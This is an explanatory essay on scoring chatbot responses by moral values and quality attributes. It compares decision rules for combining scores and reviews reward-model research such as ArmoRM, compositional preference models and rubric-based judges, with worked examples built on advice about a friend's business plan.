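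The prompt also contains five worked examples from a set of questions that human annotators had already labelled. A text-similarity program picks the examples closest to the new question, and the selection must include every possible score level. In one example, a user wants to force her husband to make friends and wonders whether to threaten a break-up. The response that recommends the threat gets 17 for care, and the one that recommends a serious conversation gets 67. The reason given for the 67 is that the response agrees with the rule "It's good to talk to your spouse about problems."

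In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, three workers each annotated every reply with a moral rule and recorded whether the reply agreed with it. To score a reply on care, the researchers counted +1 for each worker if the reply agreed with a rule about care, −1 if it disagreed, and 0 if the rule concerned something else or the reply took no side. They added the three values, which gives a total from −3 to 3, and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. A total of −2 becomes 0.17, and +1 becomes 0.67.

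A score of 100 in a worked example therefore means that all three workers linked the reply to a care rule and found that it agreed with it, not that the reply was exceptionally caring. The examples show the model a count of votes, even though the written instructions describe a scale of intensity.

Showing the candidates together lets the model compare them directly and takes fewer queries, six instead of eighteen for three candidates and six values. But the score for response A may depend on which other responses are shown with it. A kind but evasive answer could look more caring beside a brutal one than beside response C. Adams and colleagues also tested a version that scores each response alone, and one that runs the prompt five times with some randomness and averages the scores.

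The low end of the scale is ambiguous. A soup recipe shows no care for anyone, so it could earn 0 for a strong lack of care or 50 for being neutral. The definition adds that a low-scoring response "demonstrates harm", which favours 50. But a model that took "lack" literally would still score the recipe as if it opposed care.

### What one number loses

To compare Kaleido with their own method, Adams and colleagues needed to turn its three valence probabilities into one score between 0 and 1. They used

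score = P(support) + 0.5 × P(either)

so that full support gives 1, full opposition gives 0, and "either" counts as halfway. For the cycling example, convenience gets 0.14, the duty to obey traffic laws 0.56 and the right to decide how to travel 0.63. The order is reasonable, but very different judgements can produce the same number:

| What the model has concluded | Support | Oppose | Either | Score |
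|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the value takes no side | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evenly split between support and opposition | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| No idea | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Response C raises the most serious fault in the business plan and leaves out the others. It could score 0.5 on duty for two reasons. The scorer might be certain that C is neutral on duty, or it might be undecided between a high score for raising the fault and a low one for the omissions. A reviewer would want to look at C again only in the second case, but can't tell from the score which case it is.

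ValueLlama's subtraction has nearly the same problem. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, Adams and colleagues' formula equals 0.5 + 0.5 × (P(support) − P(oppose)), which is ValueLlama's score on a different scale. Unlike that formula, ValueLlama leaves the score blank when "either" is the most likely answer. But an almost even split between support and opposition still produces a score near zero, which is included in the average.

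The formula also leaves out relevance. Kaleido learned valence only from values that GPT-4 had judged relevant, so its training included no examples of how to answer for an irrelevant one. It must still divide its probability among the three answers when scoring a reply about business plans on sanctity, and the resulting score counts as much as the score for care when the reply is compared with the target profile.

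The human labels in the worked examples have the same gap. If one worker finds that a reply agrees with a care rule, another finds that it disagrees, and the third writes a rule about something else, the total is 0 and the label is 50, the same as for a reply that reminded nobody of care. Adams and colleagues deliberately let conflicting annotations cancel out to make the labels more reliable. That makes sense if the disagreement is noise, but if the reply is caring in one way and hurtful in another, the label hides the conflict that a value-attribute scorer is supposed to reveal.

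The simplest repair is to keep a second number, P(support) + P(oppose). It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on the neutral option, and 1 when it splits its probability evenly between support and oppose. This number and the collapsed score are enough to recover all three probabilities. But a rule that measures distance from a target must then specify how to use the second number.

### Who decides what the values mean

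GPT-4 generated every value and label in ValuePrism, and ValueLlama was trained partly on that data. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the values of majority groups. To check for this bias, they recruited 613 people in the United States and tried to reach groups that such studies often miss. Participants saw 683 values, rights and duties for 100 situations, and said whether they agreed with each and whether a perspective was missing.

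On average, the 613 participants agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The crowdworkers who checked the dataset's quality had been far more positive, suggesting a missing value only 0.35% of the time. Part of the difference comes from what each group was asked. The crowdworkers judged whether somebody could reasonably hold a view, while the participants said whether they held it themselves. Many participants who reported a missing perspective also wrote only "Yes", without naming it.

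The researchers found no statistically significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. But some groups were tiny, with only three Hindus and two Muslims, and an average can hide disagreements over particular items. In one entry, the idea that people should earn what they receive counted against giving things away for free. Eight of nine conservatives agreed with it, compared with four of sixteen liberals. Eleven of fourteen liberals agreed that redistributing rich people's land could make its use more efficient, but none of three conservatives did. The researchers picked these examples because the groups differed so much, so they don't show how common such disagreements are.

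The wording of a definition can favour one response over another, even when everyone accepts the name of the value. The prompt from Adams and colleagues defines care as "protecting others from harm and promoting well-being through kindness". The words "through kindness" favour response A, even if response B does more to protect the friend's savings. B could do well under the definition that the workers on *The Moral Integrity Corpus* followed, which doesn't mention manner. The examples in the prompt carry those workers' labels, so the model receives one written definition along with numeric labels based on a different one.

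A scorer given only the names of values, without definitions, can still favour some values over others. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, gave 20 language models 1,000 short Russian texts and an undefined list of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The models had to pick the value that each text expressed most clearly, and their first choice matched the reference label 68% of the time. They labelled 29.5% of the "universalism" texts (concern for all people and for nature) as "benevolence" (concern for those close to you), but made the opposite mistake only 2.9% of the time. The researchers warn that such an error can turn a demand for equal access into a story about charity. If the named values were moral foundations, a similar error would count a plea for fairness towards the score for care.

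Even with definitions, two human annotators chose the same value for only 62% of the texts. But the models' accuracy rose only to 71% on the 611 texts where both annotators confirmed the reference label, so ambiguous texts explain little of the error.

Kaleido is also given only the value's name, and it learned what "care" means from how GPT-4 used the word across thousands of situations. A developer who disagrees with that usage would have to retrain the model. With a prompted scorer, the definition is a sentence that anyone can read and change. Deleting "through kindness" might be enough to raise B's score for care, although five worked examples with the old labels would still tend to keep it low.

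## Turning several value scores into one choice

Suppose a scorer has accurately rated the three answers about the friend's business plan from 0 to 1. Duty again means being honest with a friend who is about to risk her money.

| Response | Care | Duty | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B (blunt) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C (compromise) | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

None of the three responses scores highest on every value, so the choice depends on the decision rule. Each response would be chosen under some reasonable rule.

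### Four rules

The weighted-sum rule multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and picks the highest total:

total = w₁ × care + w₂ × duty + w₃ × fairness

If each weight is one third, B wins with 0.63, while A and C tie on 0.57. Weights of 0.6 for care and 0.2 for each of the other two values give A 0.70, C 0.61 and B 0.58, so A wins.

Sorensen and colleagues use a similar sum to turn Kaleido's ratings into a verdict on an action a:

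V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here v runs over the values, rights and duties that Kaleido lists for the action, R(v|a) is the relevance of each one, and V(v|a) is its valence. Relevance serves as the weight, so nobody has to choose weights. Because valence consists of three probabilities, the sum gives three totals. The four considerations in the cycling example add up to 1.41 for support, 0.74 for opposition and 1.81 for "either". When a verdict has to be for or against, the researchers set "either" to zero, which leaves support ahead. A user who doesn't care about convenience can give it a weight of zero, and opposition then falls to 0.01.

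But relevance is a poor measure of importance. Kaleido gives health and the duty to obey traffic laws the same relevance to cycling, 0.99, even though health is a far more common reason to take up cycling.

The distance rule uses a target profile instead of weights. Adams and colleagues measure the ordinary straight-line distance between a response's scores and the target levels t₁, t₂ and t₃:

distance = √((care − t₁)² + (duty − t₂)² + (fairness − t₃)²)

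For a user whose target is 0.7 for care, 0.6 for duty and 0.5 for fairness, C is 0.08 away, B 0.30 and A 0.36, so C is chosen. This formula counts every value equally, and Adams and colleagues leave a weighted version to future work.

The floor rule rejects any response that scores below a minimum, called a floor, and ranks the rest in some other way. A floor of 0.5 on every value eliminates A, which scores 0.3 for duty. If the remaining responses are then ranked by their scores for care, C beats B.

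*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues for floors because a higher score may not matter to anyone beyond a certain level. In one experiment, GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses with a reward above −12 to be harmless. But with a floor, a small difference in score can eliminate a response. B passes with exactly 0.5 for care and would have failed with 0.49. With a floor of 0.55, all three responses fail, and the system needs a fallback, such as writing more candidates or declining to answer.

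Engineers have used rules like these for decades to balance cost against safety or speed. *SURF* (2026) lists the main families. One of them, Tchebycheff scalarization, measures how far each response falls below the best available score on each value, then picks the response whose largest gap is smallest. In the example, the best available scores are 0.9 for care, 0.8 for duty and 0.6 for fairness. The largest gap is 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.28 for C, so this rule also picks C.

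### Why no weights pick the compromise

C wins under three of these rules, but it cannot win a weighted sum if no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The average of A's and B's scores is 0.70 for care, 0.55 for duty and 0.55 for fairness, which is higher than C's scores by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05. The average therefore has a higher weighted total than C under any such weights. That total is halfway between A's total and B's, so at least one of A and B has a total at least that high and beats C.

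C is still a sensible candidate, since neither A nor B does at least as well as C on all three values. Engineers call such an option Pareto-optimal and the set of these options the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) explains the general result behind the proof. Choosing weights is like pressing a flat board against the outside of the front. The board can touch the parts that bulge outward, but it can't reach a dent, which is where C sits.

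This may not be a fault. A chatbot that chose between A and B by coin toss would score higher than C on average on all three values, so a developer who cares only about totals over millions of conversations has a reason to drop C. But this conversation involves one friend, who will get either the evasion or the full list of faults. The margins are also small. If C scored 0.05 higher on both care and duty, it would win under some weights, and a scorer could easily be wrong by that much.

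One remedy is to transform the scores before adding them. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), the transformed sum behaves like a logical "and", because a response needs a decent score on every measure to do well. The method beat plain addition in both best-of-n and training. Taking logarithms has a similar effect, since a low score then reduces the total sharply. With weights of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, A wins on the raw scores, but C wins narrowly on their logarithms.

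The philosophers Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, describe a milder version that adds the square roots of the scores. A life that scores 49 for pleasure and 49 for meaning then beats one that scores 100 and 0, by 14 to 10. They also suggest treating balance as a separate value, for example by scoring it as −2 times the gap between two other values. Adding balance between care and duty to the equally weighted sum in this way gives totals of 0.50 for A, 1.30 for B and 1.38 for C. C can win because it scores best on balance, which now counts as a fourth value.

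### "This much" or "at least this much"

Suppose the language model writes a fourth response, D, which scores 0.9 on all three values. D matches or beats every other response on every value, so it has the highest weighted sum whenever all the weights are positive. Under the distance rule with the same target, D is 0.54 from the target and ranks last, behind even A.

This result conflicts with Strong Pareto, a principle that Hedden and Muñoz defend. Under this principle, an option that is better than another in some respect and at least as good in all others is better overall. They consider the objection that people can have too much of a good thing, such as courage, which turns into recklessness. They answer that the valuable thing is being close to the right amount of willingness to take risks, not the willingness itself.

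The distance rule therefore works when a score measures an amount that has an ideal level. For example, a user might want a little deference to authority but not a lot, or might find very gentle advice cloying. But the rule makes no sense if a response that scores 0.9 for care looks after the friend better than one that scores 0.7. Many users who set care at 0.7 probably mean "at least this much".

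A selector can allow for this by counting only shortfalls from the target. D's distance is then 0, C's is still 0.08, B's is 0.20 and A's is 0.30. D wins, or C if D isn't available. Several responses may now tie at zero, so the rule needs a tie-break. A target of 1 also avoids the problem, because no response can exceed it. The tests by Adams and colleagues can't show which meaning users intend, because the correct response in those tests is the one whose human labels lie closest to the target, with excess and shortfall both counted as distance.

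### What fixed weights leave

Once a developer fixes the weights, the weighted sum gives each response a single total, and best-of-n picks the response with the highest total. A standard reward model that learned to output the same totals would make the same choices. The separate scores help if somebody can see the weights and change them. Moving from equal weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 changes the choice from B to A without retraining. If the developer learns the weights from comparisons and never shows them to anyone, little of this advantage remains.

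A rule that isn't a sum can also choose responses that no weighted sum would rank first, as the distance rule does with C. But if the target is fixed, each response still has a single score, the negative of its distance from the target, and a flexible enough reward model could learn that score too.

### What comparisons can reveal about several priorities

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) worked out when a single number can replace several priorities without losing anything. They model one person with several weighted priorities. Each priority ranks whole policies, which specify an answer to every possible prompt, but the person compares two answers to one prompt at a time.

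Their theorem requires each priority to be perfectly separable, meaning that changing only a policy's answer to one prompt from y′ to y always brings the same gain or loss, whatever its other answers are. The theorem also assumes that the person always leans towards one of the two answers. Under these conditions, the person's choices are exactly those of a model that gives each answer one score, the weighted sum of its scores on the separate priorities. The Bradley-Terry model is one such model. The policy with the highest total score is also the best policy by the weighted priorities, because the gains from separate prompts add up.

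Many ordinary ideas of fairness violate the condition. For example, a user may want the chatbot to be as frank about a sister's business plan as about a brother's. Whether B is the right answer about the sister then depends on what the chatbot says about the brother, but a comparison of two answers about the sister doesn't include that information.

Flanigan and Si show how much this can matter with the example of an adviser who is asked whether a relative or a stranger should get each of two gifts. Suppose the adviser puts a weight of 0.9 on each person getting something and 0.1 on favouring family. For the first gift, equality is a reason to choose the relative if the stranger gets the second gift, and to choose the stranger if the relative does. These reasons cancel, so the adviser chooses the relative on the basis of family alone. The same happens with the second gift. A learner that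 assumes separability concludes that only family matters and gives both gifts to the relative. By the adviser's own priorities, that policy scores 0.10, while giving one gift to each person scores 0.95.

More comparisons don't help, because the adviser would give the same answers whatever weight below 1 they put on equality. When the two sides don't cancel exactly, the learner may instead infer the wrong preference. For example, someone who wants one person to get 55% of the benefits and another to get 45% will lean towards the first person in every comparison, and the learner may give that person everything.

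A value-attribute scorer has the same limitation when it rates the fairness of one response at a time, although the examples are deliberately small and a chatbot's priorities may rarely cancel out so exactly. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons, but they have not yet worked out the method for the general case.

Dropping the other assumption, that people always lean one way, causes different problems. With equal weights, care gives A an advantage of 0.13 over B, while duty and fairness together give B an advantage of 0.20. A single score records only the difference, 0.07. Two almost identical soup recipes could have the same small difference, with neither having much advantage on any value. Flanigan and Si call the first case conflict and the second indifference, and A against B would count as a conflict under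 the thresholds they use in one set of simulations.

Standard preference data usually loses this distinction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the usual practice of making people choose even when they find two options incomparable. Flanigan and Si reviewed interviews with 20 people about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision in 18 of them. They then simulated people who could report being undecided. In one setting, the total error in the learned weights after 100 questions was 0.014 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 0.16 for simulated people who always had to choose, even though the forced choosers behaved exactly as the learner assumed. The error might be larger with real people, since they could also answer "undecided" to avoid thinking.

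### One winner among several acceptable answers

Even a perfect selector discards every response but one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misrepresents people who would accept several answers. Asked when Malaysia became independent, some people might say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that keeps only the most popular answer treats the other as wrong. The paper calls this preference-validity compression.

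A test of the idea used 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each marked acceptable by two or more participants. For 41% of prompts, the top responses tied, so the choice of a winner was arbitrary.

Some participants may have accepted almost anything. Chua and colleagues reply that participants who accepted more responses were no less likely to agree with the majority. But participants accepted 65% of all the responses they judged, and if each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The 79% figure shows that people found most answers acceptable, but it is no evidence that they agreed on which ones.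 The written reasons are more convincing. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, participants accepted both practical advice and a response about the tension between national identity and office habits.

The argument applies to value-attribute scorers as much as to standard reward models, since systems using either usually send one answer. But a selector could start by keeping every acceptable response. The floor rule already does this when it rejects A and keeps B and C. The system could then show the user both, or use the user's own target to choose between them.

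### Values that people won't trade

In a weighted sum, enough of one value can make up for the loss of another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a gain in user satisfaction could then offset a breach of privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two stricter relations, both from the philosopher James Griffin. In the first, called trumping, any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. A selector can apply this by ranking responses on the trumping value and using the other only to break ties. If care trumps duty, response A wins, and would win even with a duty score of zero.

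Griffin's weaker relation, discontinuity, holds when a person who has enough of one value would prefer any amount of another to more of the first. This matches a rule that sets a minimum score for duty, then chooses the response with the highest score for care among those that meet it. Discontinuity also seems closer to how people think about honesty between friends.

Some philosophers doubt that any fixed rule can be right. *The Specification Trap* (2025) cites Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to find. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. Neither option seemed better, but they weren't equal either. A slightly better chance of helping the war effort would have decided between equal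 options, but it wouldn't have settled his choice. A weighted sum can't represent this, because if responses A and B had the same total, adding 0.01 to A's score for care would make A the winner.

Wang suggests using several reasonable sets of weights and acting only when they all agree. In the example, equal weights pick B and the care-heavy weights pick A, so the system would report a hard choice. Raising A's care score to 0.92 wouldn't change that, and a person who was really torn would respond the same way. Wang presents the method as a concept and doesn't test it. A drawback is that the system could report a painful choice between A and B without using the compromise, C, because no weights pick it.

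Sorensen and colleagues found a simpler warning sign in how evenly Kaleido's totals were spread between the possible verdicts. When the spread was more even, people were more likely to consider the situation ambiguous or controversial. Wang objects to such measures in general, because an even spread could also come from missing information or from two options that really are equal.

Pausing also has drawbacks. Wang accepts that picking arbitrarily is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger. But a chatbot could often reasonably ask the user which consideration matters more, because it has more time than a car and a friend's savings matter more than a holiday.

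### Overlapping values and mismatched scales

A list of values can count the same thing twice. Suppose a developer adds kindness to care, duty and fairness, and each response gets the same score for kindness as for care. With equal weights, A's total is now 2.60, B's is 2.40 and C's is 2.38. A has overtaken B, although nobody decided that care should count double. The distance rule has the same problem, because it counts a gap in care twice.

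Kaleido is especially likely to count one objection several times, because it writes its own list. For the driver who honks ten times, it lists courtesy, respect for others, harmony and the duty to be a considerate driver. All four count against the honking, and they may be the same objection. The system removes items with similar wording or meaning, but it evidently kept these four.

Hedden and Muñoz argue that a list of values should contain only "genuine and distinct" respects in which something can be good or bad. They treat the regret that pluralists point to as one sign that two values are distinct. If a less kind answer leaves nothing to regret except its lack of care, kindness doesn't need a separate score from care. Correlation alone is weaker evidence that two values are the same, since honest answers might often be fair even though honesty and fairness are different. A developer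 who is unsure whether two values are distinct can split one weight between them.

Differences in scale cause a less visible problem. In the example, care scores range from 0.5 to 0.9, but fairness scores only from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose a user says that care and fairness matter equally and duty half as much, which gives weights of 0.4 for care, 0.4 for fairness and 0.2 for duty. A wins by 0.62 to 0.60, and fairness hardly affects the result. If the developer first stretches each value's scores so that the worst response gets 0 and the best gets 1, a difference of 0.1 in the original fairness scores counts as much as a difference of 0.4 in care, and B wins by 0.60 to 0.40.

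Neither result is clearly what the user wanted, because "fairness matters as much as care" doesn't specify how much fairness or how much care. The UK government's guidance on *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends swing weighting, which accounts for the gap between the best and worst options on each measure. The user would compare raising fairness from 0.5 to 0.6 with raising care from 0.5 to 0.9, and would probably give the second more weight.

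A government department can do this once for a handful of road schemes, but a chatbot has new candidates for every prompt, and the gaps change with them. Even a poor candidate can change which response wins. Suppose the language model adds a response that scores 0.5 for care, 0.3 for duty and 0 for fairness. The stretched fairness scale now runs from 0 to 0.6, which puts A's 0.5 near the top, and A beats B by 0.73 to 0.60. Developers can prevent this by setting the range of each scale once, from a large sample of responses, and asking users to weigh improvements across those fixed ranges.

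## Reward models that also report named attributes

A developer who doesn't want to ask users for weights can train a model to learn them. An attribute-head reward model is a network with several outputs, called heads, that each score a response on one named attribute. Most attributes are qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Another step combines the scores into the one number that best-of-n needs.

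### ArmoRM and its learned weights

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which has 19 heads. In ordinary comparison data, a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM learns from the ratings themselves, drawn from eight datasets and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

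They started with a standard 8-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3 and froze it. The frozen network turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers. Each head multiplies those numbers by its own coefficients and adds up the results. Training chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared difference between the head's scores and the recorded ratings. If a response has no rating for an attribute, it isn't used to train that attribute's head.

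A small gating network then sets the weights. It reads only the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained it on about a million comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and helpfulness to count more in a maths question. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, they are the same for every candidate response, and the choice among responses follows a weighted-sum rule.

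Length caused a problem. Scores on most attributes were highly correlated with the score for verbosity, so non-negative weights would have favoured long answers. The researchers corrected each score before weighting it:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity

Each attribute's score is reduced by λ times the verbosity score, with λ chosen separately for each attribute so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. If λ is 0.4 for helpfulness, a rambling answer that scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.44, while a concise one that scores 0.70 and 0.40 drops to 0.54 and ranks higher. The correction works on average for one dataset, so a length bias may remain on other kinds of prompt. It also penalises answers that are helpful because they are long.

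On RewardBench, which tests how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the standard reward model it was built on. It gained about 11 points each on reasoning and difficult chat questions, and lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. The researchers didn't report a version with fixed weights, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the named attributes, the gating network or the extra training data.

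### Qualities and moral values

Qualities are easier to combine than moral values because people mostly agree on whether more or less of them is better. Nearly everyone wants a more correct answer, but users differ on how much deference to authority they want. A developer can therefore reasonably use everybody's comparisons to learn how much weight to give correctness. Verbosity is an exception, since people differ in how much detail they want.

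A quality score rates how good the response is as an answer, while a value score rates what it favours. Responses A, B and C to the question about the friend's business plan could all be clear, accurate and relevant, and so have similar quality scores but very different scores on duty. The word "honesty" can refer to either kind of score, since Response A could be honest with the user while advising the user to hide doubts from the friend.

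Attributes with the same name can be defined differently. ArmoRM has two heads for helpfulness, one trained on ratings by about 200 people in the United States and the other on GPT-4's ratings under different instructions. Its honesty head was trained only on GPT-4's ratings, so it predicts how honest GPT-4 would rate a response.

### Compositional preference models

Trained heads need rated examples, but a general-purpose language model can score attributes without them. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) had a model score each response from 1 to 10 on 13 questions. The questions covered helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factual accuracy, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, and attention to the user's context and preferences. The response's measured length was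 a fourteenth feature.

The researchers rescaled every feature to have an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted which response people preferred. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the 14 features.

They built one version with scores from GPT-3.5 and another with scores from the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 XL. For comparison, they trained Flan-T5 XL as a standard reward model on the same data. The two datasets were HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, which contains forum posts and replies.

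Fitting 14 weights leaves much less room to learn accidental patterns in the training data than adjusting 3 billion parameters does. To test this, Go and colleagues trained two compositional models and two standard ones, with the two models in each pair trained on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. In each pair, they took the response that model A scored highest among up to 256 candidates and scored it with model B. If A's high score came from a quirk in its training data, B's score should be lower. The two scores stayed much closer together for the compositional models than for the standard ones. The compositional models were already consistent when trained on about 500 comparisons.

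Another experiment tested for over-optimisation, the reward hacking that becomes more likely as n grows. The researchers treated a separate reward model's scores as the truth and trained each type of model on its labels. They then checked whether the trained model's score and the separate model's score rose together as n increased. A rank correlation of 1 means they always did.

Finally, each model chose the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 compared that choice with a random one from the same 16. Claude 2 is a language model, so these win rates don't directly measure what people prefer.

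| Model | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 | 58.8% | 56.4% |

On HH-RLHF, the compositional Flan-T5 model clearly beat the standard one of the same size. On SHP, the difference in win rate was well within the margin of error. The GPT-3.5 results are less certain than they look because the researchers tested that version with at most 16 candidates, too few to cause much over-optimisation, and ran its win-rate test only once.

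Much of the advantage also came from using a general-purpose model to score responses, rather than from scoring separate attributes. When Go and colleagues kept only the helpfulness score, the Flan-T5 version still won 70.7% of the time on HH-RLHF, keeping about three quarters of its lead over the standard model. With six features it won 75.4% of the time, slightly more than with fourteen. A standard reward model trained on far more data won 82.9% of the time, more than either compositional version, so the method may be most useful when comparisons are scarce.

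Developers may not need to choose the features by hand. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose features and kept those that best helped a second language model reproduce the original text. Preference models built on these features matched or outperformed ones built on expert-written features.

### Learning from comparisons and ratings together

Careful ratings by people are expensive. HelpSteer2, one of the few large collections, has about 20,000 rated responses, while developers have many times more comparisons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network on both kinds of data in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. A single-number head learns from the comparisons through the Bradley-Terry loss, and the attribute heads learn from the ratings through squared error. Unlike in ArmoRM, both losses also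 adjust the shared network.

The ratings should teach the network distinctions that a bare win or loss hides, such as the difference between a correct answer and a long one. The comparisons should teach it which responses are better overall, which the attribute heads can't learn well from a small set of ratings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues proved that, after ideal training, a response's average attribute score m and its single reward s satisfy

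m ≥ c × s − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high reward then guarantees a minimum average attribute score, provided that c is above zero and ε is not too large. For c to be above zero, the ratings taken together must rise with people's preferences.

This assumption is reasonable for helpfulness and correctness but weaker for moral values. The guarantee also covers only the average. If most raters choose kindness over candour, a response could get a high reward with a high score for care and a low one for duty, and the inequality would still hold.

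According to a second theorem, joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head. Both kinds of data carry information about the shared network's parameters, so using them together makes the parameter estimates more precise. The proof assumes plentiful data, a network flexible enough to represent the true scores, and attributes that correlate positively with overall preference.

The measured gains were large. These are average RewardBench scores for models built on Mistral 7B:

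| Training data | Single-number head: alone | Single-number head: joint | Attribute heads: alone | Attribute heads: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comparisons; 20,000 responses rated by people | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |
| 400,000 comparisons; 240,000 responses rated by GPT models | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |

Joint training helped more with the smaller datasets, as the argument implies. Some of the gain could have come from using two datasets instead of one. To rule this out, the researchers also converted a set of ratings into comparisons and trained on both forms, which added no new information. The attribute heads still gained about 6 points on each of two datasets, although they started close to 50, the score for guessing. The paper also claims that a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed one ten times larger, but the margin was only 0.2 points (89.0 against 88.8).

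Joint training also reduced over-optimisation. In tests with a small Gemma model, a separate reward model scored the responses chosen from sets of up to 405. The standard reward model's choices got worse as the number of responses grew, while the jointly trained model's choices kept improving. With the larger Mistral model and unfamiliar prompts, the standard model showed no clear decline either.

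In these tests, the single-number head of the jointly trained model did about as well alone as both kinds of head combined. A developer can therefore use named ratings to improve a reward model without showing anyone the attribute scores.

### Experts that nobody named

Several heads can also learn from comparisons alone. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained such heads, called experts, along with a router that weights them according to the prompt. Ordinary training produced experts that behaved almost identically and received almost equal weights, so they added penalties that made the router use few experts for each prompt while spreading prompts across all of them, and that kept the experts' score gaps uncorrelated.

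They tested the result on forum posts from four subject areas, without telling the model which area a post came from. For each expert, they looked at the 50 prompts that gave it the most weight. On average, 84.8% of these came from the expert's main subject, compared with 60.8% under ordinary training. Accuracy at predicting preferences fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

A developer can adapt such a model to one person by changing only the router. In a test on seven preferences, including humour, creativity and scientific rigour, adjusting it with 50 example comparisons per preference raised average accuracy by 25.8 points, to 72.1%. The same procedure with ordinary experts added 9.6 points. ArmoRM gained only 0.6, so named heads aren't necessarily easy to recombine. None of its 19 heads covers humour, for instance. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark of individual users' preferences, the new experts gained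 2.5 points.

However, these experts are labelled by the kind of prompt they handle, not by the values they favour. The researchers had a language model write each label by summarising the prompts that the expert handled. One label was "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", and another covered requests for advice on personal, professional or academic challenges. The advice expert would have the same label whether it favoured kindness or candour.

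### Criteria for a single prompt

Attributes such as helpfulness have to be vague enough to fit every prompt. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as whether an answer about a medicine mentions a particular side effect. The system from Jia and colleagues writes its criteria after comparing two responses. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses its criteria from the prompt alone, so they are fixed before any response is available.

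One method has a language model study pairs of responses and propose criteria that separate the preferred response from the rejected one. The method then learns a weight for each criterion and a way to select six for a new prompt. RubricBench is a test set of 1,147 pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges. A general-purpose judge model using the learned criteria chose correctly on 82.8% of these pairs. The same judge scored 83.1% with criteria written by people, 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself and 55.2% with none. A leading single-number reward model scored 61.0%.

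The six selected criteria also needed good weights. When the researchers weighted them equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%. The single-number model still scored higher on average across three general benchmarks, 90.3% to 87.2%, and did much better on safety.

OpenAI's CoVal dataset collects criteria from the public for prompts on which people's values differ. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. For each prompt, participants ranked four responses and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

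The full version keeps conflicting criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. This makes the core version clearer, but it favours the dominant view.

In the full version, each criterion that a response meets adds the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For example, an average rating of 6 adds 12 if 16 people rated the criterion, and 6 if only one person did. The score is the sum divided by the highest achievable total. The core score is the share of criteria met.

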